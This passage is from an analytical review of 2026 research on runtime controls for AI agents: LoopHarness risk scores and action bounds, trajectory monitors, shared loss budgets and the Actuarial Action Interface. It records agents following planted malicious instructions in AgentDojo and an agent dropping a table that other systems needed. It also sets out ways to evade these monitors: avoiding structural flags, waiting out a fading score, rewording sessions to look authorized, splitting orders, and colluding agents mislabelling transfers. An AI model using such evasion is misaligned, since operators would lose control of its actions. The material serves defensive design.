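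Normally γ is less than 1, so the score fades. Once LoopHarness detects what Wu and colleagues call a structural flag, γ becomes 1 permanently and the score can no longer fall. A structural flag is a breach that a fixed rule can establish, such as a forged source, altered memory or the return of rejected work without a new authorization. Without one, even a high score based on serious evidence fades. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker's main way around the retained score is to avoid structural flags.

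The rule takes the larger of two numbers instead of adding them, so the score records the worst evidence so far. Ten warnings of 0.3 leave the score at 0.3. LoopHarness does add up risk over recent rounds to decide whether to use a stronger model for the arbiter's check, but this sum does not carry over into the score.

As the score rises, the governor reduces the agent's privileges in steps until the agent can only read. Some tasks also have their own threshold, and the governor blocks them when the score exceeds it. If the score reaches its maximum, the governor halts the loop and refers the matter to the operator.

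Only evidence of an attack or a breach raises the score that LoopHarness carries into later rounds. If an action is high-impact or a reviewer is undecided, LoopHarness sends the action to a more thorough review in the same round. If high impact also raised the score, an agent could be blocked for doing its assigned job. Suppose an operator wants an agent to delete expired customer records, and each deletion counted as a risk of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the first deletion would block the next.

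The record is useful only if an attacker can't erase it. LoopHarness gives each entry in its memory log a code, which it calculates from a secret key, the entry and the previous code. Changing an entry makes the codes fail the next check. Regular checkpoints also cover the log's length, the risk score and the counters, so shortening the log or lowering a counter fails the check too. Restoring an earlier version of the log leaves the counters unchanged, so a restart can't set them to zero, which did happen to the Medtronic pump's count of active insulin. These protections work only if the agent can't get the secret key.

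### The limit on irreversible actions

LoopHarness also has a budget for irreversible actions. An action counts against the budget if it is unauthorized under fixed rules or if evidence links it to an attack. The rules check whether the agent had a valid permit for the action, whether the action was within scope, whether the task came from a source with the necessary authority, and whether the operator's instructions covered it.

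Wu and colleagues prove that the average number of unauthorized irreversible actions in a series is at most

B + m − 1 + m/δ_M

however many rounds the series has. The symbols mean:

- B is the budget, the number of charged actions at which the governor halts the loop.
- m is the largest number of irreversible actions the agent can take in one round, which is also the most it can take between two checks of the budget.
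- δ_M is the lowest probability that the arbiter detects a round containing an unauthorized action that the fixed rules accepted.

The first part, B + m − 1, covers the actions that the rules reject. At the last check before the halt, the count is at most B − 1, and the agent can take at most m more actions before the next check. This maximum holds for every series, even if the arbiter's model cooperates with the attacker, because it does not depend on a model's judgement.

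The remaining part, m/δ_M, covers unauthorized actions that the rules accept, and it depends entirely on the arbiter's model. Each round with such an action has at least a δ_M chance of ending the loop, so there are at most 1/δ_M such rounds on average, each with at most m actions.

With a budget of 3, at most 4 irreversible actions per round and a detection probability of 50%, the bound is 6 + 8 = 14 actions. If the detection probability is only 5%, the bound is 6 + 80 = 86. Nobody has measured this probability, δ_M, directly. When Wu and colleagues tested 18 variations of an attack that adapted to their system, the system countered about 51% of attempts in the worst case, but this figure includes attempts that the fixed rules could stop. The proof also assumes that the agent cannot bypass the governor's count.

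The difference between the two parts matters most for harm from permitted actions. A $50 refund within the agent's permissions satisfies all four rules and does not count towards B, so stopping the four-hundredth such refund in a day depends on the arbiter's model. Wu and colleagues exempt approved actions on purpose, because otherwise a long period of legitimate work would look like a runaway agent. The operator can limit how often the agent completes a particular job, but must set that limit in advance.

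For the same reason, LoopHarness would probably not have stopped the accounting agent's paid calls. It has a rule for agents that keep acting without making progress, but the rule applies only when the risk score is already at least half its maximum. The budget also ignores the size of each action, as any count of actions does. The proposal in the next section instead measures actions by their possible loss.

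### The experiment

Wu and colleagues took 200 harmless tasks from an existing safety benchmark and arranged them in series of ten rounds. They tested five kinds of attack, with 200 series for each. The attacks contained no suspicious text, and the final task was always one the agent could legitimately perform. The violation was in the surrounding records, such as when a rejected task returned without a new authorization or someone altered the stored memory after a crash. Each attack had a clean counterpart with the same task and correct records.

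| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| Safeguards that start afresh each run | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| The same, with a fading risk score | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| The same, with a checker that reads only the agent's final answer | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| The same, with an audit after the last round | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| LoopHarness | 0.1% | 96.9% |
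| LoopHarness, with the agent's own model as the checker | 0.1% | 92.9% |

LoopHarness let one attack in 1,000 succeed and barely interfered with legitimate work. Without it, attacks succeeded about as often as the agent completed clean tasks, because nothing distinguished attacks from clean tasks and the agent carried out both. The checker that read only the final answer lowered both rates by more than nine percentage points, so it was stopping tasks more or less at random.

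Wu and colleagues then removed one component at a time. With each removal, the success rate of the attack that the component was meant to stop rose by 96 to 97.5 percentage points. Removing the governor also let through the attack that waits for a score to fade, which they had not predicted, because the score prevents nothing unless the governor acts on it.

They tested the fading separately, with a warning of 0.8, a threshold of 0.5 and a score that fell by 30% each round. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

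| Quiet rounds before the sensitive task | Score starts afresh | Score fades | Score stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0% |

This matches the formula, which gives a wait of two rounds for these values.

The gap between 97.6% and 0.1% makes the main result look more impressive than it is. Each attack broke a rule that one component of LoopHarness was built to check, and the other set-ups mostly lacked the information needed to detect the violation. The experiment shows that the components work as intended and that each one is necessary, but it can't show how well they would handle an attack that nobody had planned for. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure how the system generalizes.

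A second set of attacks used tasks that were not used in tuning. These attacks left evidence within the runs, so ordinary safeguards already stopped most of them. Over twenty rounds, 6.2% of the 485 attacks succeeded against those safeguards, and none succeeded against LoopHarness. Both experiments used a single random seed and one combination of models, with deepseek-chat as the agent. The tasks also arrived on a fixed schedule, which is easier to screen than a busy queue open to outsiders.

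### A record that nobody can clear

Because the score never falls, an attacker can also raise it deliberately. Wu and colleagues tested an attack designed only to do this. With ordinary safeguards, the agent still completed every task in every series, but with LoopHarness it left at least one task unfinished in each. None of these series recorded a forced halt, which would have brought in the operator, so an agent in this state could remain partly disabled for a long time before anyone noticed.

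False alarms can have the same effect, and the chance of at least one grows with each run, as it does for failures. If a harmless run has a 1% chance of setting off a structural flag, the score is more likely than not to be stuck after 69 runs. LoopHarness did not wrongly halt any of the 97 clean series of twenty rounds, but that result is consistent with a true wrongful-halt rate of 3% per series. At that rate, a loop of 1,000 rounds would have a 78% chance of at least one wrongful halt.

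Statistical methods can keep the risk of a false alarm from adding up over repeated checks. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes one that raises an alarm when a run's scores so far would be, say, 20 times as probable in a failing run as in a successful one. A successful run then has at most a one in 20 chance of ever causing an alarm, however long it lasts. The same method could cover a whole series of runs, though it needs a good estimate of normal scores.

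LoopHarness also needs a way to clear the record. Wu and colleagues recommend an explicit clearance that the system can authenticate and that applies only to a specific area, but they have not built or tested one. The person giving it would need to see what triggered the flag and whether anyone has fixed the cause. Otherwise, clearances could become as routine as the limit increases at Morgan Stanley.

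### Monitors that judge a whole run

Other monitors from 2026 combine evidence over a run. DreamGuard, by Lin and colleagues, uses a small neural network to update an estimate of risk before every action. It intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long runs, and each check took 25 milliseconds, which is fast enough to use on every call. In a live test it kept 73% of cases safe while preserving 90% of the agent's usefulness. However, its risk estimate fades within a run and resets at the start of the next.

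*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called DART that adds up changes in the model's internal state without reducing the weight of older ones. When the total passes a threshold, DART adds a safety reminder to the conversation. This reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 84% to 25% on one benchmark and from 97% to 52% on another.

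In DART, ordinary steps shifted the internal state slightly, and over a long run these shifts could hide a real attack. The monitor at first caught only 7–40% of attacks on the second benchmark, but 60–85% after the researchers corrected for the drift. Any running total of estimated risk can drift in the same way. If each harmless action adds 0.01 on average when it should add nothing, a thousand of them add 10.

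Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, change how the agent chooses its actions. Before each action, their software condenses the run so far into a signal and feeds it into the model. Attack success fell below 8%, compared with about 20–34% for the best competing defence. The method makes harmful actions rarer but does not limit their number, because the outcome still depends on the model. Like DART, it requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model over the internet generally can't use either.

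Many monitors raise alarms at the wrong time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts. On harmful tasks split into parts, a good monitor gave a harmful run a higher score than a harmless one about 95% of the time. But the monitors that judged the agent's actions raised their first alarm between the first harmful step and the completion of the harm in only 33–50% of cases. Most of the other alarms came too early, often during preparation. An early alarm can still prevent the harm, but it also interrupts agents that might have done nothing wrong, and the interruption would be permanent if the risk score never fell.

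A monitor can still miss attacks when it has the full history of many runs. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) gave one model the complete log of each of 26 attacks spread over many sessions, and it caught 23. After another model reworded the sessions to look like authorized work, it caught only 13, although the logs filled less than 15% of its context window. The same model caught 19 when it received only the 50 most suspicious messages. These numbers are small and the attacks were synthetic, but they suggest that selecting the right evidence matters more than keeping all of it.

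LoopHarness keeps its record for one loop, so it would not connect parts of a task that someone had split across several user accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built to detect such tasks. It groups similar requests from different accounts and adds up the highest suspicion scores in each group. If the sum is high enough, a language model reviews the requests together. Only a few requests need this review, so about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay.

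With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 81–87% of the divided attacks and wrongly refused 2–3% of harmless conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 75% at a similar rate of false alarms. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the first monitor caught 66% and the second caught 55%. A large provider would have a far higher ratio of harmless to harmful conversations.

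## The irreversibility budget: one account of possible loss for many agents

LoopHarness counts the irreversible actions in one loop, but this does not limit the total money a group of agents might lose. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose a shared account for all agents working for the same principal. Each action adds a charge based on the money the principal might never recover.

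The main example is a company with fifty purchasing agents. Each agent buys for one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000, subject to a rate limit. The company will accept at most $250,000 of exposure over a trading day. On a normal day the agents buy at different times and stay within this tolerance. Then a supplier's price alert gives all fifty a good reason to buy at once. Every order passes the checks on the agent that placed it, but one order of the maximum size from each agent would commit the company to $2.5 million.

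A shared account lets any agent use whatever the others have not used. If the company instead divided the $250,000 among the agents in advance, each would get only $5,000, which is too little to cover a typical order. Most of the budget would also go unused on days when only a few agents needed to buy.

### What an order costs the budget

The company can often cancel an order, return the goods or resell them, so it rarely loses the full price. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore set the charge at the 95th percentile of the loss that remains after recovery, which is the amount that this loss will exceed in 5% of cases.

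In their simulation, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, but the share varies from order to order. In the worst 5% of cases, it loses more than 52%. The charge is therefore

0.52 · order value

and a typical $15,000 order costs the budget $7,800. Thirty-two such orders bring the running total to $249,600, and the system refuses the next one.

This looks very cautious. Orders lose only $3,750 on average, so 32 of them lose about $120,000, less than half the tolerance. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the total is only about $12,000. The large margin matters only when losses are linked or the charges are wrong.

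Software outside the agent sets the charge for each action by looking it up in a trusted register, which identifies the action by the tool, the address of the service and the format of the request. A misled agent can propose an irreversible transfer, but it can't lower the charge by labeling the transfer refundable. If the software can't identify an action, it applies the highest charge of any type that might match. The charge can still be wrong if the person who wrote the register's entry made a mistake.

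Some losses, such as leaked data or a damaged reputation, have no sensible price in dollars. When losses have no common unit, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest a separate budget for each kind, but they did not test this.

### Reserving, confirming and cancelling

Each agent has its own budget and also draws on its workflow's budget and the organisation's. Before an action starts, the software checks whether the charge fits in all three. If it does, the software reserves the amount in each. Otherwise it reserves nothing and refuses the action. The check and the reservation form a single step, so two agents can't both reserve the same remaining budget.

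When the action goes through, the agent's software confirms the reservation, and the charge stays in the total. If the action does not happen or the company reverses it, the software cancels the charge, and the money becomes available again.

Suppose three agents in one workflow each have $20,000 left in their own budgets, and each wants to place a $15,000 order:

| Event | Left for the workflow | Left for the organisation |
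|---|---|---|
| Start | $17,000 | $40,000 |
| Agent A reserves $7,800 | $9,200 | $32,200 |
| Agent B reserves $7,800 | $1,400 | $24,400 |
| Agent C asks for $7,800 and the software refuses | $1,400 | $24,400 |
| Agent A's supplier has no stock, so A cancels | $9,200 | $32,200 |
| Agent B's order goes through, and B confirms | $9,200 | $32,200 |
| Agent C asks again and reserves $7,800 | $1,400 | $24,400 |

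Agent C's first request was within its own budget and the organisation's, but the workflow's budget blocked it. This left money for the organisation's other workflows.

Networks often deliver a message twice, so a repeated confirmation must count only once. The account must also keep its reservations through a crash. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler let old reservations expire when the budget runs low, which frees money that a crashed agent would otherwise hold forever. But if the order went through and only the confirmation was lost, expiry would remove a real exposure from the total. Asking the supplier before releasing the money would be safer.

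The arithmetic takes almost no time. In a test on one machine, reserving and confirming across all three levels took 2.6 microseconds. The test kept the account in memory, without saving it to disk or coordinating with other machines, so a real system would be slower.

### The simulation

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated the fifty agents over a trading day of 1,000 time steps. Routine purchases would normally use about 85% of the budget. For 50 of the steps, a price alert made each agent a hundred times as likely to place an order. They repeated the simulation 300 times with different random numbers.

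Losses exceeded the tolerance in all 300 simulations when each agent had only a size limit and a rate limit, but never with the shared budget. The comparison also included a circuit breaker, which stops every agent once observed losses reach the tolerance.

| Control | Average loss, relative to the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Separate limits on each agent | 2.4 times |
| Circuit breaker that learns of losses 50 steps late | 2.2 times |
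| Circuit breaker that learns of losses immediately | 1.03 times |
| Shared budget | 0.48 times |

The circuit breaker works well if its information is current. When that information was delayed by as long as the burst itself lasted, the breaker was hardly better than separate limits. A billing alert that arrives a day late has the same weakness. The problem matters more for purchases because a company may not know for weeks how much of an order's cost it can recover.

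The difference grew with the number of agents. Separate limits were safe with ten agents, but losses reached 9.7 times the tolerance with two hundred and 48 times with a thousand. Under the shared budget, losses stayed at about 0.48 times the tolerance. The figure of 48 follows almost directly from the set-up, because a thousand agents place twenty times as many orders as fifty and the tolerance stayed at $250,000. A company with a thousand purchasing agents would probably accept more risk than that. With separate limits, though, it would still have to remember to lower each agent's limit whenever it added more agents, which a shared budget makes unnecessary.

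The budget's perfect record is also not very surprising, because the charges came from the same probabilities that determined the losses. A full budget loses $120,000 on average, and random variation would almost never raise that loss to $250,000. The simulation shows that the accounting works if the charges are right.

In another test, an attacker tried to move $1.5 million by splitting it into orders below the $50,000 limit. Separate limits let all of it through. The shared budget let through $459,000, however small the pieces, because the charges add up to the same amount. This used up nearly the whole budget, so the attacker could also block the company's legitimate purchases. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget reduced the amount that got through to $200,000.

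Resetting the budget each period weakened it, as the 72% figure from the three-period attack shows. Adding a single long-term limit of 1.5 times the tolerance either stopped the agents' work altogether or made no difference, depending on the case. Routine purchases use about 85% of the budget each period, so they alone would use up that limit before the end of the second period. A useful long-term limit has to leave room for all the routine work in the time it covers, which also leaves room for a patient attacker.

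### Work refused after a burst

With a budget equal to the tolerance, the agents could make all their routine purchases before the burst, but only 14% of the purchases they proposed during it. Some of the refused orders may have been good, since the price really had changed. The budget was empty after the burst, so routine purchases stopped until the next reset. A company that runs out of budget at ten in the morning may be unable to order supplies for the rest of the day.

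The obvious remedy is a larger budget, but when the budget was doubled to $500,000, losses exceeded the tolerance in up to 33% of the simulations. A full budget loses 48% of its value on average, so the average loss would be about $240,000, which is close enough to the tolerance for ordinary variation to push losses over it. A budget somewhat above the tolerance might be reasonable for a company that is confident in its charges. When the budget was halved instead, 93% of routine orders still went ahead.

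Separate budget limits for each workflow reduced the damage that one group of agents could do to another. When a faulty workflow and a normal one shared a single budget, the normal workflow completed 48% of its work. When each workflow could use at most 60% of the budget, the normal one completed 89%. The limits reduce flexibility somewhat, because a workflow with an unusually busy day can't use all of the budget that the others leave.

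The simulation probably overstates how much work would be refused, because it never returned money to the budget after a cancellation or refund. A real system would do this throughout the day.

### Wrong charges and wrong labels

Setting charges too low has the same effect as setting the budget too high. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved every charge, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of simulations, almost exactly as often as when they doubled the budget. The problem would not show in the account, because the running total would still be within the limit.

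Charges that are too high cause refusals instead. At four times the correct charge, only 5% of the proposed value went through. Employees would quickly notice the refusals and complain, so it makes sense to start with high charges and reduce them as evidence accumulates. The company can compare each charge with the final loss once it knows how much it recovered. This comparison works well for frequent purchases but poorly for rare actions, where collecting enough cases may take years.

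A budget allows much more work if it distinguishes between types of action. In a mix of refundable and final purchases, a budget that charged each type separately allowed 1.8 times as much value as one that charged the full price of everything. The ratio fell to 1.2 when the types had similar risks.

But the more the charges differ, the more an attacker gains from a false label. When colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, they could move $1 million, and losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of simulations. The trusted register is supposed to prevent this, but it would fail if an entry were wrong, for example because a supplier had changed its refund policy and nobody had updated the register. A company that can't keep its labels accurate would do better with fewer types and higher charges.

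### Losses that occur together

The price alert made the agents buy at the same time, but in the main simulation it did not affect how much the company recovered on each order. In reality, the same event often affects both the timing of purchases and the amount recovered. If the price spike turns out to be brief, every agent has overpaid for goods that are now hard to resell.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested this by lowering the average recovery during the burst from 75% to 25%. Losses then exceeded the tolerance in 59% of simulations, although the account stayed within budget. A full budget holds orders worth about $480,000. The company stays within its tolerance only if it loses no more than 52% of that amount, but it lost an average of 75% on orders from the burst.

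Raising the charges when a burst begins helps only if the software detects the burst almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, losses still exceeded the tolerance in 39% of simulations. With a delay of ten, raising the charges worked no better than leaving them unchanged. During the burst the agents proposed about 2.5 orders per step, which at $7,800 each would use up an untouched budget in 13 steps. Routine purchases had already used part of the budget, so little remained by the tenth step.

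An operator can avoid this race by adding a short-term limit to the budget. If the agents could use at most a tenth of the budget in any 50 steps, the burst would use up $25,000 at the old charges, and the software would have time to correct them. But the agents would miss more of the good opportunities when a price change is genuine.

For evidence of how often agents act together outside a simulation, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, τ-bench and AgentDojo. They used a fixed vocabulary to pick out actions with outside effects, such as payments, deletions and sent messages. These made up 22% of all tool calls.

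On 165 τ-bench tasks with at least three attempts each, agents took the same outside actions across attempts at the same task far more often than chance would predict. This is weak evidence about a company's agents, because agents given the same task should take the same actions if they do it properly.

AgentDojo provides a better test because agents with different tasks met the same malicious instruction, which the benchmark's researchers had planted in a shared resource. For a typical instruction, 84% of the runs took the same kind of outside action, and the lowest share for any instruction was 48%. But the vocabulary has only a few broad kinds of action, so two agents that each sent a message would count as agreeing even if the messages had nothing in common.

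Both results suggest that a shared cause can make many agents act alike. They can't show how often such causes arise in normal business, or whether the resulting losses would also be linked. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler conclude that linked actions are "the common case", but two benchmarks aren't enough evidence for that.

### When charges may be added

Adding up 95th percentiles can go wrong even when the losses are independent and every charge is correct. Suppose a contract has a 4% chance of losing $100 and otherwise loses nothing. Its 95th-percentile loss is zero, because the chance of any loss is below 5%. Two such contracts have a

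1 − 0.96² = 7.84%

chance of at least one loss. That is above 5%, so their combined 95th-percentile loss is $100, although their charges add up to zero.

A budget would therefore allow any number of these contracts. With 200 contracts that each have a 4% chance of losing $50,000, the average total loss is $400,000, but the running total stays at zero. Many common actions carry this kind of risk. Deleting a folder, for example, is usually harmless but occasionally disastrous, and a 95th-percentile charge leaves out the disaster if its probability is below 5%.

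Expected shortfall fixes this. It is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, rather than the loss at which those cases begin. For one contract, the worst 5% consists of the 4% in which it loses $100 and another 1% in which it loses nothing, so the average is $80. The table compares expected shortfall with the percentile and the ordinary average.

| Measure | One contract | Sum of two charges | Two contracts together |
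|---|---|---|---|
| 95th-percentile loss | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Average loss | $4 | $8 | $8 |
| Expected shortfall | $80 | $160 | $103.20 |

Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori prove in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* that the combined expected shortfall can never exceed the sum of the separate ones. In the worst 5% of cases for the two contracts together, the first contract's average loss can't be higher than its average in its own worst 5%, and the same is true of the second. Adding these two bounds gives the result, and the proof doesn't require the losses to be independent.

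The combined 95th-percentile loss is never more than the combined expected shortfall. So if the sum of the expected shortfalls is within the budget, the total loss has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the budget. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* (Tasche, 2002) states that no smaller measure can guarantee this if it depends only on the probabilities of the losses and meets the standard requirements for combining risks.

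Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge the problem with percentiles. They chose percentiles because operators know them and they take little compute to simulate, but their design would also work with expected shortfall. In their example, with the same recovery rates, the switch would raise the charge only modestly, from 52% to about 60% of an order's value, and the budget would hold 28 typical orders instead of 32. The company could then no longer take on the risk of rare disasters without a charge to its budget.

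Banks have had a similar problem. Acerbi and colleagues report that banks commonly estimated their overall risk by adding up the percentile losses of separate trading desks, often because the desks used different computer systems. The true risk could have been much larger than this sum.

Percentile charges can be too low for rare, independent losses, but they add up exactly when all the losses rise and fall together. If the fifty agents' orders always had the same recovery rate, and it varied from day to day as in the main simulation, a full budget would lose more than $250,000 on exactly 5% of days, as intended. The failure in 59% of simulations came instead from the burst, which changed the odds on each order while the charges still reflected an ordinary day. Expected shortfall would not have fixed that either, because a loss of 75% is also more than 60%.

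### Privacy budgets and expected costs

Differential privacy has a budget that can rely on addition. An organisation that publishes statistics about people, such as a census bureau, adds random noise to each result so that nobody can infer much about any one person. A number ε measures how much a result may reveal. Including or removing one person's data may change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 1.11 when ε is 0.1.

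Each publication reveals a little more, and someone could combine many of them. Because the factors multiply, the exponents add:

total ε = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

Ten publications at 0.1 each add up to at most 1, or a factor of about 2.7. The bound holds against every possible attack, including attacks by people who have other information about the person (*DPolicy*, 2025).

An analyst may choose the next question after seeing earlier answers, much as an agent chooses its next action. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016), by Rogers and colleagues, proves that the sum of the ε values remains a valid limit even if the analyst also chooses each ε along the way. *DDUO* (2021) describes how privacy software can use this result through an odometer, which keeps the running total, or a filter, which halts the computation if the total would exceed the limit. Choosing each ε along the way doesn't weaken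 the limit from simple addition, but it slightly weakens the bound from a more complicated formula that gives tighter totals.

The theorem on expected shortfall covers only a fixed set of losses, not an agent that chooses its next action after seeing how its earlier ones turned out. An agent that took larger risks after a loss could exceed the budget more than 5% of the time.

Privacy budgets also have a more basic advantage. The software adds the noise itself, so it can calculate ε without any information about the outside world. The loss on a purchase depends on suppliers, markets and what the other agents are doing, so software can only estimate it, and a better method of adding up losses does not correct errors in those estimates.

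Average losses also add exactly, whether or not the losses are linked, as the table of contracts shows. Constrained reinforcement learning uses this fact to train an agent by trial and error while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. But a limit on the average still allows rare, large losses. An agent with an expected cost of $1,000 per run could cost nothing in 999 runs and $1 million in the next. Constrained training also doesn't track a running total once the agent is at work. It could make an agent less likely to reach its budget, but it can't replace the budget.

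### The earlier budget for military agents

The term "irreversibility budget" comes from *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a proposal for governing military AI agents. Sahoo was concerned that a series of minor, separately authorized actions could commit a force to something nobody had decided to do.

Every tool call receives a score between 0 and 1. Reading a database scores 0, and transmitting an authorization to release a weapon scores 1. The agent adds up the scores, and when the total reaches a budget set by the commander, it must pause until a person authorizes it to continue. It must also show its planned actions and the total they would reach, so the commander can step in earlier.

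Groups of agents also have a collective budget. In Sahoo's worked example of a mission with eight surveillance drones, each drone has a budget of 5.0 and the group has a budget of 25.0. The individual budgets add up to 40, so the collective budget would stop the group if every drone used more than about 3.1. Sahoo did not test the system in a simulation or in the field.

The scores are easy to understand but hard to add sensibly. Twenty small movements at 0.05 each count the same as one weapon release, so a budget of 5.0 could be far too strict for movements and far too generous for weapons. Dollar losses are easier to add because two losses of $500 are as bad as one of $1,000, at least for a company that can afford both.

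The thresholds also conflict. Sahoo scores human control as the lowest of six measures, one of which is the share of the irreversibility budget that remains. If the score falls below 0.6, the agent may take only reversible actions. A drone would therefore be limited to reversible actions once it had used more than 40% of its budget, and would never reach the point at which it is supposed to ask for more. A commander who wanted a drone to be able to use 5.0 units would have to set the budget at about 12.5.

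Mohammadi and Bindschaedler cite Sahoo's proposal and argue that simple addition suits a few agents under close human supervision, but not large groups whose losses are linked. But their own account also adds up charges, so it fails for the same reason when recovery rates fall together. Their actual improvements are measuring loss in money, assigning charges outside the agent, and refusing any action that would exceed the budget. Sahoo's agent pauses only after its total reaches the limit, so its last action can push the total over.

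### Who may grant more

In Sahoo's framework, the commander sets the budget and replenishes it. This is practical during a mission, when there may be no time to consult anyone else. But a commander under pressure to finish the mission has a strong reason to keep replenishing the budget.

In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's proposal, when the budget is empty, the software can refer an action to someone with the power to approve it. The approver creates a separate allowance for that action, which the software records, and the budget's limit stays the same. Anyone reviewing the account later can distinguish the losses the company planned for from those it accepted as exceptions. At Morgan Stanley, by contrast, employees raised the customer's limit.

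The number of exceptions needs a limit too. In the simulation, an approver who could allow up to 50 actions per day restored 93% of the routine purchases that would otherwise have stopped after the burst. These exceptions added $75,000 of exposure, or 30% of the tolerance. That seems worthwhile for a rare event, because the company avoids running out of supplies and knows how much added exposure it has accepted.

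It would be a bad trade to make every day. Over 20 trading days, the exceptions would total $1.5 million, and the company would in effect have a daily tolerance of $325,000 that nobody had chosen. The simulation's measure of success counts only losses that nobody approved, so it would not show this. The budget would score perfectly even if an approver accepted every request and it therefore limited nothing.

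A company could prevent this by capping the total of exceptions over a longer period. With a cap of $300,000 a month, the approver could allow four days like the one in the simulation. After that, someone more senior would have to decide whether to stop or openly raise the tolerance. That person should not work for the team that wants the purchases, just as the Market Access Rule does not let a broker's customer control its own limits.

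Like the supervisors at Morgan Stanley, the approver needs to know more than the details of a single request, especially whether many agents are responding to the same event. If forty agents each ask to place a $15,000 order because of one price alert, the approver should treat the requests as one decision about $600,000 of purchases. Approving them may still be right, but charges based on an ordinary day are no longer a good estimate of what the company could lose.

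## The Actuarial Action Interface: a price and a safe substitute for each action

When a shared budget is empty, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's software refuses the next action or passes it to an approver. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes replacing the action with a safer one. For example, if an agent tries to delete a database table and too little budget remains, the system logs the proposed deletion and leaves the table in place.

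Chen calls this design the Actuarial Action Interface because it prices actions roughly as an actuary prices insurance. It is an ordinary program between the agent and its tools. It doesn't use a language model to make decisions, and the same proposal in the same circumstances always gets the same result. The agent has no passwords or keys for the database or the payment system, so it can act only by sending proposals to the program. The program deducts the price of each action it allows from a reserve, which serves as the budget.

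### Seven classes of action

The program classifies each proposal by up to five facts: whether it moves money, how much, whether it binds an outside party, whether it adds to or changes stored data, and whether the change is reversible. These facts come from the tool's technical description, not from the agent's own explanation. The program applies the tests below in order and stops at the first that fits.

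| Class | Test | Example | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside commitment | Binds someone the system does not control | Emailing a customer | Refer to a person |
| Large payment | Moves more money than the cap | Issuing a large refund | Draft for approval |
| Small payment | Moves money, up to the cap | Granting store credit | None (free) |
| Deletion | Removes or overwrites data irreversibly | Dropping a table | Log entry |
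| Edit | Removes or overwrites data reversibly | Updating a row | Dry run that records what would change |
| Addition | Only adds data | Inserting a row | None (free) |
| Reading | Changes nothing | Viewing an order | None (free) |

A payment that also commits the company to a supplier counts as an outside commitment, because the commitment is harder to undo than the payment. The operator sets the cap in advance. The cap does not rise with the reserve, because otherwise a company with a large reserve could start treating large refunds as small ones.

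The substitutes serve the same purpose as the fallback controller in runtime assurance. As with a fallback controller, the operator chooses them beforehand, and the program can always carry them out without a further substitute. But the F-16's fallback controller flies the aircraft until it is safe, whereas a substitute replaces only one action, and then the agent continues.

### Quote, bind and commit

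Each proposal goes through up to three steps:

1. **Quote.** The program works out the class, finds the substitute and estimates the price. Nothing outside the program changes yet.
2. **Bind.** If the price fits within the remaining reserve, the program deducts it and issues a token, a signed permit for that one action. If not, it carries out the substitute. As with the irreversibility budget, the check and the deduction form a single step, even when several agents share a reserve.
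3. **Commit.** The software that performs the action accepts the token only if the action, the rules and the relevant data are the same as at the quote. If another process has added customer records to the table in the meantime, the program has to quote again.

When a proposal is unclear, the program lists up to five actions that the agent might plausibly have meant and records the highest of their prices, without asking the model to explain. This prevents an unclear proposal from getting a lower price than a clear one.

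### What the price covers

The price is an estimate of how much more loss the action could cause than its substitute, plus a safety margin. Suppose the operator accepts a 5% chance that total losses exceed the sum of the prices. Chen divides this 5% among the actions. With 200 actions, each may have at most a 0.025% chance of causing a loss greater than its price.

If no action's loss exceeds its price, the total loss cannot exceed the sum of the prices. The chance that at least one action's loss exceeds its price is at most 200 · 0.025% = 5%, whether or not the losses are independent.

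Chen's rule avoids the problem with adding up 95th percentiles. The contract with a 4% chance of losing $50,000 would have a price of $50,000 instead of zero.

Prices this cautious must account for rare losses. A method that assumes nothing about how losses are distributed needs about 4,000 comparable past cases to estimate them, and few companies have that many comparable table deletions. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) adds that standard calibration methods can fail when the agent changes its behaviour in response to the prices. As of May 2026, Chen had not checked on separate data whether the prices covered losses as often as the guarantee requires.

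### One deletion and one refund

In one of Chen's tasks, an agent has to retire a database table that appears unused, although other parts of the system depend on it. The agent proposes to drop the table. This would irreversibly remove data without moving money or binding an outsider, so the program classes it as a deletion. The price is about 6,359 units, on the same scale as the simulated dollar losses.

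With a reserve of 500, the program writes a log entry and the table stays in place. With a reserve of 6,500, it deducts the price, issues a token and lets the agent drop the table, which causes a loss of $1,350. The guarantee holds because the loss is well below the price, but the company has lost a table it needed. The reserve limits what the agent's mistakes can cost, but the program does not check whether an action is a mistake, and it does not return the unused 5,000 or so to the reserve.

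For refunds, Chen's revised design uses a price that depends on E, the total paid so far to the same customer of the same merchant:

Φ(E) = 1.5 · (E − 50) when E is above $50, and 0 otherwise.

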